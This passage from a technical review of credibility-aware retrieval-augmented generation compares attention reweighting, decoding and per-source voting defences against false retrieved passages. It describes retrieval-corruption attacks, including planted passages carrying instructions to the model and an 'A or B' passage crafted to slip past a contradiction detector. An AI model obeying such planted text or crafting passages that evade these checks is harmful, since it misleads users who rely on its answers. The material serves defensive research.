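The tests also suit CrAM's formula, because the rescaling always silences at least one passage in the selected heads and every set of passages tested contained a false one. When the researchers added a second and third false passage supporting the same wrong answer, CrAM's performance fell less than that of the other methods. They did not test it on sets in which every passage was true, where it would silence a true one. Most ordinary searches are probably closer to having only true passages.

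### Changing every head

To check whether the choice of heads mattered, Deng and colleagues also applied the reweighting to all of them, using ideal scores.

| Model | Dataset | Four true passages only | CrAM on every head | CrAM on selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Natural Questions | 27.6% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | TriviaQA | 55.3% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama2-13B | Natural Questions | 28.9% | 29.5% | 33.6% |
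| Llama2-13B | TriviaQA | 62.5% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions | 33.1% | 22.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | 64.3% | 51.5% | 64.4% |

The paper concludes that selecting attention heads is necessary. However, doing so added only 0.4 to 4.1 points for Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-13B, compared with about 13 to 15 points for Llama3-8B.

That exception is strange, because the effect of changing every head can be worked out mathematically. Multiplying attention weights by a score s and rescaling them is the same as adding ln s to the raw scores before the softmax. An ideal score of 0 adds minus infinity, which is how models already mask out tokens. If every head masks the false passage, no other token can receive information from it, and the model should answer as if the passage were absent, apart from a gap in the position numbers of the surrounding tokens.

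Changing every head came within five points of the four-passage score for Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-13B, but fell 11 and 13 points short for Llama3-8B. The position gap or a detail of the implementation might be responsible for this shortfall, but the formula alone doesn't explain it. Anyone who applies CrAM to a new model could check the code by giving a passage a score of 0 in every head. The answers should nearly match those from a prompt without the passage.

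### The comparison with CAG-13B

Deng and colleagues also compared CrAM on Llama2-13B with CAG-13B, which Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same model. With ideal credibility scores and one to three false passages, CrAM had the higher F1 in every case. F1 here measures word overlap between the output and the listed answer.

Much of CrAM's F1 lead over CAG may come from answer length. CAG learned to write explanations, and extra words lower F1 even when the answer is correct. The researchers therefore counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. CrAM still scored higher in most cases, but by this fairer measure the two methods look closer than they do by F1.

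The scoring rule can greatly change CAG's results. Pan and colleagues reported an exact match of 50.9% for CAG-7B on HotpotQA, using a rule that accepts longer outputs. Jiang and colleagues got 5.8% on the same question set with different passages, and attributed the low score to the model's long explanations.

### CrAM on multi-step questions

Jiang and colleagues also ran CrAM in their test of ReliableRAG, described earlier, where the model received 10 or 20 Wikipedia passages and one false passage for each question. The table shows the exact match percentages for CrAM and for writing the same scores in the prompt.

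| Model | Question set | Ideal scores: prompt | Ideal scores: CrAM | Estimated scores: prompt | Estimated scores: CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | HotPotQA | 43.1 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-7B | MuSiQue | 18.1 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama3-8B | HotPotQA | 48.4 | 50.8 | 38.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.7 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 19.2 |
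| Llama3-8B | MuSiQue | 20.1 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | HotPotQA | 45.1 | 37.2 | 35.1 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MuSiQue | 16.4 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.7 |

Putting credibility scores in the prompt won seven of the nine comparisons and tied one when the scores were estimated, and it won six even when the scores were ideal. These results nearly reverse those of Deng and colleagues, who found that scores in the prompt barely helped two of their three models.

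Each team tested its own method against the others, and a rival's method rarely gets the most careful tuning. The questions also differed. An answer that combines facts from several passages suffers if CrAM weakens any one of them, and estimated scores rate more true passages low than ideal scores do. With ideal scores, CrAM stayed within five points of plain RAG without the false passage in all nine cases, so the mechanism worked roughly as intended. It did worse when the scores were less accurate.

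These results make it hard to recommend CrAM over a labelled prompt for multi-step questions. The attention version of CrEst, covered earlier, scales attention similarly and also beat plain RAG by only a small margin.

### OpenDecoder: training a model to use the scores

*OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's attention and fine-tunes the model to work with the change. Its scores measure relevance. Each passage's score is its similarity to the question, plus half of a language-model reranker's estimate and half of an estimate from a model that predicts how well a search has worked. The system divides each total by the highest in the set and gives the question and instructions a value of 1.

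OpenDecoder applies the scores at a different point from CrAM. It multiplies the raw score z by the passage's value before the softmax:

attention weights = softmax(passage value × z)

Multiplying z by a passage's credibility value can increase attention to passages with low credibility. With a value of 0.25, a z of 2 becomes 0.5, and eᶻ falls from 7.4 to 1.6, as intended. But a z of −2 becomes −0.5, and eᶻ rises from 0.14 to 0.61, so a passage that the head had almost ignored gets more attention because of its low value. A value of 0 doesn't exclude a passage either, since e⁰ is 1. Training may teach the model to compensate, but adding this formula to a model that wasn't trained with it would be risky.

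The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with ten passages. They replaced the last five with three partly relevant and two irrelevant ones, then shuffled the order. The table shows average exact match over five question sets. RbFT, another fine-tuning method, trains a model to detect faulty passages and extract the useful parts.

| Passages given to the model | Plain RAG | Ordinary fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
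|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten search results | 29.2% | 28.2% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| Five of the ten replaced | 28.5% | 28.1% | 28.7% | 30.8% |
| All ten irrelevant | 12.6% | 20.7% | 21.9% | 23.9% |

OpenDecoder beat RbFT by 0.7 to 2.1 points and ordinary fine-tuning by about three to four. On ordinary search results, adding the scores alone raised average F1 from 29.7 to 32.7. The complete method, which also trains on noisy passages, reached 34.9.

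Mo and colleagues expect the model to fall back on its memory when every passage has a low score. Dividing by the highest score removes this information, because the best of ten irrelevant passages still gets a score of 1. The gain in the last row must therefore come from the training or from differences among the irrelevant passages.

Rescaling by dividing by the highest score worked better on simple questions, while CrAM's formula worked better on multi-step ones. A third rescaling method, which made the value fall steeply with a passage's rank, did much worse than either.

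The researchers say that reliability or authority scores could replace relevance scores, but they did not test this, and their tests used irrelevant text as noise rather than false claims. With relevance scores, OpenDecoder would direct more attention to a forged passage that matches the question well, such as the Einstein passage. Adapting OpenDecoder to use credibility would require retraining it with credibility scores and false passages. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not benefit consistently even from relevance scores.

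### Changing the output probabilities

A system can also adjust the model's probabilities for each possible next token instead of its attention weights. It runs the model separately on each passage and combines the predictions as it generates the answer.

*Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) uses a weighted product. It raises a token's probability under each passage to the power of that passage's weight, then multiplies the results and rescales them. Suppose the Röntgen passage gives "Röntgen" a probability of 90% and "Einstein" 5%, and the Einstein passage gives the reverse. With equal weights, the two names are equally likely. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, "Röntgen" becomes about ten times as likely as "Einstein".

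The method sets these weights by entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads over different tokens, so passages that lead to a confident prediction count for more. This should help against vague or irrelevant passages, but it does little against clear false statements, which can make the model as confident as true ones do. Credibility scores would fit naturally as the weights instead.

Adila and colleagues compared the complete method, which includes this product, with CrEst. The method scored below plain RAG in 15 of 18 comparisons. It scored 0% with Gemma 7B on HotpotQA, so at least that run may have failed for technical reasons.

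Contrastive decoding instead subtracts one prediction from another. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for the score of a token w:

score(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the one to move away from, and a and b set their strength. Context-aware decoding, a common version, takes p₊ from the model with the passages and p₋ from the model without them. This pushes the answer towards the retrieved text, whether that text is true or false. A credibility-aware system would instead take p₊ from a trusted passage and p₋ from a doubtful one.

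The subtraction can also promote absurd words. Let a and b be 1, and suppose a sensible word has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while a nonsensical one has 0.001 and 0.000001. The sensible word scores ln 2, or 0.7, and the nonsensical one scores ln 1,000, or 6.9. A decoder therefore has to restrict the choice to words that are already plausible under the preferred prediction.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own confidence to choose which two passages to contrast. Before answering, the model judges whether each passage contains enough information to answer the question, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the passage's score. At each token, the system adds a second score for how concentrated the model's prediction from that passage is on a few tokens. It then contrasts a high-scoring passage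 with a low-scoring one, more strongly when their scores are further apart.

The evaluation used several standard question sets and a new one, DRQA, built from 568 invented company facts, such as how much food waste a grocery chain had cut. Models could not already know the answers, so they had to choose between one correct document and others that were wrong, outdated or off topic. The method had the best average score of those tested, with its largest gains on DRQA.

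A wrong document and an outdated one both appear to answer the question, so both should get a high "yes" score. The researchers also gave the wrong documents tentative wording, such as hedges in chat messages, to make them realistic. A method based on confidence may pick up on that wording, which a forger would leave out. These experiments don't directly test credibility in decoding. A direct test could replace the "yes" score with a credibility score from outside the model and give older documents lower scores.

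### Practical limits

CrAM and OpenDecoder work only on open-weight models, and the decoding methods need the probabilities of far more tokens than a company's API normally returns. Decoding from separate passages also takes more computation, because with ten passages the model makes ten predictions for every token of the answer.

CrAM needs tuning for each model, and Deng and colleagues also selected heads separately for each dataset. For Llama3-8B, testing every head on one example took two minutes on an A40 data-centre graphics processor. They estimate less than 43 minutes in total with ten examples for ranking the heads and 75 for choosing how many to change. Ranking with 100 examples, as in the main experiment, would take over three hours. Changing the number of ranking examples changed results by at most four points, so ten are probably enough. Each example needs a question, true passages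 and a false passage with a known wrong answer. If all the false passages come from one generator, the chosen heads may work better on that generator's style than on false passages written by people.

The CrAM experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the three models in the original paper date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model may make better use of labels in the prompt, as Llama3-8B already did, so CrAM would improve its answers less. CrAM also gives the model no reason for discounting a passage, so users get no warning that a source is weak unless the builder also adds a label.

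A builder with an open-weight model should try excluding low-scoring passages and labelling passages with their credibility in the prompt before trying CrAM, using the same credibility scores for all three. The comparison should include questions whose retrieved passages are all true and have similar scores, because CrAM's rescaling is most likely to do harm in those cases.

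## Answering from each source separately and weighing the answers

Most of the methods covered so far put doubtful passages in the same prompt as trusted ones, where a false passage can affect how the model reads the others. A system can avoid this by asking the question once per source, with only that source's passages, and then combining the answers. This needs only ordinary model calls, so unlike CrAM it works with models available only through an API.

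### From passages to votes

The model answers from one source's passages at a time, and the system drops unsupported answers and groups equivalent ones. Each remaining source then counts as a vote for its answer's group, and the system picks the group with the most votes or the largest total weight. RA-RAG uses these steps to estimate reliability.

Answering from each passage separately limits the damage one passage can do. If ten passages share a prompt, one containing an instruction to ignore the others can change the whole answer, whereas with separate answers it can change only one vote in ten.

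Grouping answers by their exact text would separate "There are 24 hours in a day" from "Each day has 24 hours". Hwang and colleagues' RA-RAG instead groups two answers if a language-inference model finds that each implies the other. This rule should still separate "2018" from "November 2018", since the year doesn't imply the month, and that would split the vote for 2018.

### Equal votes in RobustRAG

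*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and normally gives each answer one vote, regardless of who published the passage. For multiple-choice questions, the most popular option wins. For open questions, the system extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a word within an answer adds no votes. The model then answers from the common keywords alone, without the passages.

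By default, a keyword must appear in at least three answers or one fifth of them, whichever is smaller. That means two answers out of ten but only one out of five, so with five answers a single false passage can get its keyword onto the list. The list is alphabetical and leaves out the counts, so the model can't tell from it that four passages supported Röntgen and one supported Einstein.

Equal votes make some answers provably safe. Suppose an attacker adds one false passage to a list of ten and pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. If one option gets five votes from the remaining nine and the runner-up gets three, one more vote can't change the winner, whatever the false passage contains. In general, the winner's lead among the genuine passages has to be larger than the number of false ones. Xiang and colleagues report certifiable accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer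 is correct and provably stays correct.

The RobustRAG experiments tested Mistral-7B on 100 news questions from RealtimeQA, with ten Google results per question. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy was 81% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 71% if one passage was false, whatever that passage said. In the open-ended version, which used keywords, the figures were 71% and 38%. The attacks tested did much less damage than the worst case allows. When a planted passage contained instructions to the model, RobustRAG scored 72% and plain RAG 5%. With five false passages out of ten, the guarantee covered no questions.

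### RA-RAG's weighted vote

RobustRAG treats passages from a careful publisher and a fabricator the same way. RA-RAG multiplies each source's vote by a weight from its estimation loop. The weight is N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the source's estimated reliability.

Hwang and colleagues give an example with six sources. The question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back, and the correct answer is November 2017.

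| Source | Estimated reliability | Answer | Weight, 6w − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | I don't know | No vote |
| 2 | 0.26 | November 2018 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | November 2017 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | I don't know | No vote |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11/2018 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.93 | I don't know | No vote |

2018 wins by two to one when every source's vote counts equally, but 2017 wins by 4.34 to 1.48 when the votes are weighted. Three of the four reliable sources had nothing on the question, so the two unreliable sources were a majority of those that answered.

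The totals are not probabilities. ACCU, the truth-discovery model described earlier, gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of 2017 if each question has nine possible wrong answers, as in this benchmark.

### The benchmark of invented sources

Hwang and colleagues built the sources, so they knew how reliable each one was. They took 1,600 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote nine accurate passages in different words, and three passages supporting each of nine wrong answers. Each source covered about 60% of the questions. For each question it covered, a source held either three accurate passages or three false ones, and its reliability determined the probability that they were accurate. RA-RAG estimated the reliabilities from 200 questions, and they tested it on the other 1,400.

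In the mixed setting, source reliabilities varied continuously around an average of 0.6. RA-RAG beat the other practical methods, and its lead grew as the number of sources rose from four to nine. In the extreme setting, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time, and the researchers called the 10% sources adversaries. The table gives accuracy for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions with nine sources. The model scored 0.253 without any passages.

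| Method | 1 adversary | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.612 | 0.503 | 0.458 | 0.409 | 0.294 |
| RobustRAG | 0.676 | 0.540 | 0.457 | 0.368 | 0.201 |
| One equal vote per source | 0.740 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.557 | 0.327 |
| RA-RAG | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.672 | 0.558 |
| Weighted vote, true reliabilities | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.699 | 0.670 | 0.558 |

When one of the nine sources is an adversary, weighting the answers makes no difference. With more than four adversaries, equal voting gets worse quickly, and with seven it scores 23 points lower than RA-RAG. RA-RAG stays within a point of the version given the true reliabilities.

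With four adversaries, answering from each source separately and counting the votes equally scores about 18 points higher than plain RAG, and weighting the votes adds another six. Some of the 18 points may come from reading more passages, because plain RAG received ten in total and the voting method received three from each source.

RobustRAG probably did badly because it counts passages instead of sources. Three passages from one adversary all support the same wrong answer, which is enough to meet RobustRAG's default threshold.

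Even perfect weights give a score of only 0.558 with seven adversaries, mostly because the two remaining good sources often don't cover the question. Each gives an accurate passage on 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.9), so at least one does on 79%. Llama3-8B found the listed answer in an accurate passage only about 80% of the time, so the score could not have been much above 0.6.

As explained earlier, RA-RAG's scores could be much lower if the adversaries agreed on their wrong answers.

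### Consulting four sources instead of a thousand

Calling the model once per source takes a lot of compute when there are many sources. RA-RAG therefore starts with the most reliable source and works down, skips sources for which the model answers "I don't know", and stops when it has four answers. Hwang and colleagues measured how much this saves with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions.

| Sources available | Sources consulted | Model calls per question | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
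|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 10 | 6,272 | 0.744 |
| 10 | Until four answer | 6.79 | 4,251 | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | All | 1,000 | 627,115 | 0.780 |
| 1,000 | Until four answer | 8.66 | 5,415 | 0.768 |

With 1,000 sources, stopping after four answers cut token use by 99.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Skipping sources with nothing relevant matters a great deal. When the system used the four most reliable of the 1,000, whether or not they covered the question, accuracy was 0.689.

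The 99.1% saving is relative to querying all 1,000 sources, which nobody would do in practice. In a separate timing test, RA-RAG with 1,000 sources took 1.82 seconds per question, compared with 0.32 seconds for plain RAG. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources beforehand took 14.8 hours on one GPU.

The loss of accuracy was also small partly because there were many good sources. If the cost test used the mixed setting, as the timing test did, about nine of the 1,000 sources would have a reliability above 0.96. The four that RA-RAG consults would then nearly always be right, so it would hardly matter how the system combined their answers. A collection with only a few good sources on each subject would be a harder test of the vote.

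### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

Separate answers can also be used only to choose passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each passage alone and drops the "I don't know" answers. A language-inference model then compares every pair of answers and marks a conflict when it gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads these passages together and writes the final answer. With up to 20 passages, a computer can check every possible set in milliseconds.

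Suppose four passages support Röntgen, Einstein, Röntgen and Einstein, in order of rank. The two Röntgen passages form one consistent set, and the two Einstein passages form another. The system picks Röntgen because that set contains the top-ranked passage.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust rank at all. Xiang and colleagues left it out of RobustRAG because an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have defended their rankings for more than two decades, so planting a page at the top is much harder than planting one lower down. The dispute matters little in the basic method, which uses rank only to break ties.

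The basic method would get the *Shameless* question wrong because the two sources for 2018 outnumber the one for 2017. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing the consistent set with the largest total weight rather than the one with the most passages. With RA-RAG's weights, this would select 2017, but they did not test it.

They prove two guarantees. One assumes that the true passages never contradict one another and that the detector finds a conflict between every true passage and every false one. Then, if fewer than half the passages are false, the largest consistent set contains exactly the true ones.

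The other guarantee allows the detector to make mistakes. It assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are false and that the detector's errors on different pairs are independent. With m true passages, the error rates must satisfy

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where ε₁ is the rate of false alarms between two true passages and ε₂ is the rate of missed conflicts between a true and a false one. The constants μ and δ are small positive numbers (μ below 1/2 and δ below 1), and e is 2.718. Under these conditions, the chance that a false passage gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, once that number is large enough.

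With 20 passages, four of them false, and μ = 1/4, the detector must raise false alarms on less than 1.6% of pairs and miss at most about 25% of conflicts. With 100 true passages, the limit on false alarms is 0.25%. Retrieving more passages doesn't make the detector more accurate, so the guarantee is least likely to hold for the long lists it is supposed to cover.

The simulations are more useful. With false alarms on 5% of pairs and 20–40% of conflicts missed, false passages rarely got in until there were more than about three among ten passages, or seven among twenty.

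The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when given ten passages. In the attack columns, one of the ten is a planted falsehood. The 100 news questions come from RealtimeQA. GPT-4o scored the 50 generated biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | News, no attack | News, false passage ranked 1st | News, false passage ranked 10th | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false passage ranked 1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
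| Plain RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 79.3 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, but it loses six points on news when the false passage is ranked first. Differences of a few points on 100 questions are weak evidence, but ReliabilityRAG scores far higher than RobustRAG on biographies.

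An attacker who knows the method can write a passage that avoids contradiction. Shen and colleagues planted a passage that led the model to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B the false one. The detector rarely marks "A or B" as contradicting "A". In a version of the method that samples from 50 passages, this raised the share of questions on which a top-ranked false passage was kept from 61% to 72%. Accuracy did not fall (57.8% against 55.2% for the ordinary attack), because the final model usually chose the answer that the other passages also supported. The detector's errors are not independent, though, since the same wording causes it to miss the contradiction in every pair.

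### EvidentialRAG: keeping the disagreement

Voting picks a winner even when the sources are almost evenly split. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead measures how much the passages disagree and, depending on the result, answers, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

A small model reads each passage and gives each candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. If there are M candidates and their scores for a passage add up to E, an answer with score e gets a belief of e/(E + M), and the remaining M/(E + M) is uncertainty. For example, if the only candidates are Röntgen with a score of 8 and Einstein with a score of 0, the belief in Röntgen is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2.

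Suppose a second passage gives Einstein a belief of 0.8. The conflict between the two passages is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their joint uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such beliefs, discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the uncertainty is only 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 even though the passages disagree. EvidentialRAG moves 60% of the conflict into the uncertainty, which becomes 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35 and declines if it is 0.65 or above. In between, as here, it tells the user that the sources disagree.

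The system combines passages one at a time, and their order can change the outcome. For example, a third passage might support Röntgen as strongly as the first. If this third passage comes last, the final uncertainty is 0.22 and the system answers "Röntgen". If the Einstein passage comes last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. The system also computes the average conflict over all pairs of passages, which does not depend on the order, but uses it only as a diagnostic.

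Hossain and colleagues compared EvidentialRAG with Corrective RAG, which checks the retrieved passages and takes corrective action when they look poor. On questions from the CRAG benchmark with unreliable or contradictory passages, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's outputs contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG. EvidentialRAG also acknowledged and summarised 51.2% of the conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG.

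EvidentialRAG also declined to answer 39.2% of questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. If no refusal contained a false claim, the error rate among the remaining outputs was about 57% for EvidentialRAG and 60% for Corrective RAG, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. Many of the extra refusals were justified, since 72.5% of EvidentialRAG's refusals were on questions that the passages could not settle, compared with 55.3% of Corrective RAG's. The two systems' exact-match scores were almost equal on ordinary CRAG questions.

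EvidentialRAG treats all passages as equally reliable, which the researchers list as a limitation. One untested change would be to multiply a passage's beliefs by its source's reliability and add the belief this removes to the passage's uncertainty. If the Einstein passage came from a source with a reliability of 0.1, its belief would fall from 0.8 to 0.08. Combining it with the first Röntgen passage would then give an uncertainty of 0.22, and the system would answer "Röntgen".

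### Where separate answering fails

Answering from each source separately can fail when a question needs several passages. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One source names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. The right answer from each source alone is "I don't know", so there are no answers to weigh. RA-RAG's tests avoided the problem by keeping only single-step questions, even from HotpotQA, which was designed for multi-step questions.

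RobustRAG can put several passages in each group. With three to a group, one version recovered a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one false passage corrupts a quarter of the votes. Hwang and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each. But a system that got each of two steps right 75% of the time, independently, would get both right only 56% of the time.

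Long answers are hard to vote on because two biographies of the same person, for example, rarely match as wholes. Reducing them to keywords loses most of the content. Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 with plain RAG and 64.8 with RobustRAG's keyword method. A second RobustRAG method, which adds up the next-word probabilities from each passage, scored 71.2 but needs access to those probabilities. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of the loss by letting the model read the chosen passages together, but any false passage among them can again influence the whole text. Hwang and colleagues propose dividing a biography into questions, such as the person's age and home, and writing the text from the winning answers.

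**False sources in the majority.** Only passages that address the question count toward the majority. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues used, only 26% of passages for the RealtimeQA questions contained the correct answer. At that rate, two or three of ten passages would contain it, and three false passages that agreed could outvote them. Weighting the sources helps if the false ones already have a bad record, but not if they are new or have been reliable until now. A later section covers a test of separate forecasts under attack.

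**A question can have more than one right answer.** One of Hwang and colleagues' examples asks where the synthesis of new DNA from existing DNA occurs. Equal voting gave "nucleus", and RA-RAG gave "origins of replication", the listed answer, which was supported by a source with an estimated reliability of 0.93. The benchmark counts "nucleus" as false, but human cells copy most of their DNA there, and the origins of replication are the points on the DNA where copying starts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has trouble with questions that have several right answers. They suggest that a system could look for several large consistent sets and summarise each, or ask the user what the question means.

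## What happens when credibility scores are inaccurate

RA-RAG performed almost as well with estimated reliabilities as with true ones, but Hwang and colleagues gave each source in the benchmark one fixed reliability for all subjects. Real scores go wrong even when nobody tampers with them. A rating can be outdated or missing, and a good newspaper sometimes gets a fact wrong that a careless blog gets right.

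### When labels help and when they hurt

Suppose two passages conflict and the system labels one of them as more credible. Let a be the probability that the label favours the right passage, and f the probability that the model follows the label. When the model doesn't follow it, it answers correctly with probability b. Then

accuracy = f·a + (1 − f)·b

Without labels the accuracy would be b, so the labels change it by f·(a − b). The table uses b = 0.6.

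| How often the model follows labels (f) | Labels right 90% of the time | Labels right 60% | Labels right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The more closely a model follows credibility labels, the more it gains from accurate labels and loses from inaccurate ones. Labels improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the model would be without them, so labels that help a weak model can harm a strong one. For example, a model that resolves 90% of conflicts correctly without labels loses accuracy if it follows labels that are right 85% of the time.

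The formula assumes that the model follows right and wrong labels equally often. Data from Ravikiran and Vohra allow a rough check, because they also ran prompts in which the "subject expert" had chosen the correct option. Pooled over their four models, accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, 84.9% when the expert was right and 30.0% when the expert was wrong. Solving 0.849 = f + (1 − f) × 0.499 gives f = 0.70 for right hints, and solving 0.300 = (1 − f) × 0.499 gives f = 0.40 for wrong ones, so the models could partly tell good hints from bad. At these rates, including an expert's hint improves accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time, whereas the simple formula puts the threshold at 50%.

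That estimate is probably too generous, because Ravikiran and Vohra picked the wrong options at random. Many of them were easy to reject, whereas a false passage usually supports a plausible answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, made the test harder by using the wrong option that another model found most convincing. The four recent models they tested followed a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 90%. In a further comparison, the suggested answer was right on half of the questions. When its source was described as trustworthy, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. With b = 0.6, labels that are right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 8 points for a model that follows them as often as Opus 5 did, and by 29 points for one like Sonnet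 5. Labels that are right 40% of the time would lower accuracy by 5 and 20 points.

Reducing only the harmful part of this obedience is hard. When the researchers added prompts that warned the models against deferring to the user, the models also followed trustworthy sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87). In two small open-weight models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to the user. This also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

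Shapira and colleagues judge a model's change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct. By this standard, a model that follows a source labelled 90% accurate is not at fault the one time in ten that the source is wrong, so a builder who wants fewer such errors has to improve the labels.

### Errors that remain in a good score

Even a perfectly accurate reliability score sometimes favors the wrong passage. Suppose one source is right on 90% of yes/no questions and another on 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the better source is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability that only the weaker one is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the better source is right in 86% of disagreements. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, that figure falls to 63%, and a model that could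 resolve two thirds of the disagreements correctly by reading the passages would do better that way than by following the scores.

The more reliable source may also lack the answer. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* reports that its system's accuracy fell to about 34% when the weight on reliability was raised to 1.0, because the ranking then neglected relevance.

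A site's overall credibility score can be misleading when its reliability varies by topic. Suppose three quarters of a site's articles are about politics, where it is right 95% of the time, and the rest are about health, where it is right 55% of the time. Its overall reliability is 85%. A second site is right 75% of the time on every topic. Both scores are correct averages, but when the two sites disagree on a yes/no health question, the higher-scoring site is right only 29% of the time, which is much worse than guessing at random.

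Separate scores for each topic would fix this but need more evidence. Dividing 200 checked answers from a source among ten topics leaves 20 for each, so each topic's score has a standard error of about 0.1, three times that of the overall score. A compromise is to pull each topic's score towards the overall one. If the first site got 11 of 20 health questions right, adding 20 imaginary answers at its overall rate of 0.85 gives (17 + 11)/40, or 0.70. That is still too high, but the first site now ranks below the second.

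If a trusted account were hacked, it would keep its good score until the next run of RA-RAG's estimation loop. Rerunning the loop may not be enough if it keeps all the old answers. Suppose an account was right on 90% of 200 past questions and its new owner is right on 10%. The running average doesn't fall to 0.5 until the new owner has answered another 200. An average over only the latest 20 answers would react faster. Its expected value would drop below 0.7 after about six answers from the new owner, while a source that was still 90% accurate would fall that low by chance in only about one window in 400. This works only if the system can find out which of the new answers are wrong, which is slow for breaking news.

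**Missing ratings.** The default label for unrated sources may imply a difference in accuracy that hardly exists. If unrated sites are right 70% of the time and medium-rated ones 75%, labelling unrated sites "low" and siding with the medium-rated site gives the right answer in only 56% of yes/no conflicts between the two. The builder can check a sample of answers from unrated sites to choose the right default. Some methods produce the same error by design. AuthRank, for example, gives little authority to the first report of a new threat.

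Whether a credibility score is wrong can depend on the list of ratings it is checked against. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sites cited in Google's AI-written summaries with the links on the first page of results. The cited sites were more credible on three rating-based measures, including the study's main score and Media Bias/Fact Check. A score computed from a graph of sites showed a very small difference in the other direction, which was not statistically significant.

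### Experiments with better and worse scores

The clearest evidence of how much labelling errors hurt performance comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which Pan and colleagues replaced their retriever's labels with ideal ones, giving a high label to the passages needed for the answer and a low label to everything else. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Question set | CAG-7B, retriever's labels | CAG-7B, ideal labels | CAG-13B, retriever's labels | CAG-13B, ideal labels |
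|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.340 | 0.626 | 0.408 | 0.656 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 0.562 | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| ASQA | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.525 |

The gain from ideal labels is largest on MuSiQue, where each question comes with 20 passages and up to 90% of them are distractors, and smallest on ASQA, which has five passages per question. These results are an upper limit for this kind of training, but they don't predict how well publisher ratings would work, because ideal labels show the model where the answer is and even a perfect rating of a newspaper can't.

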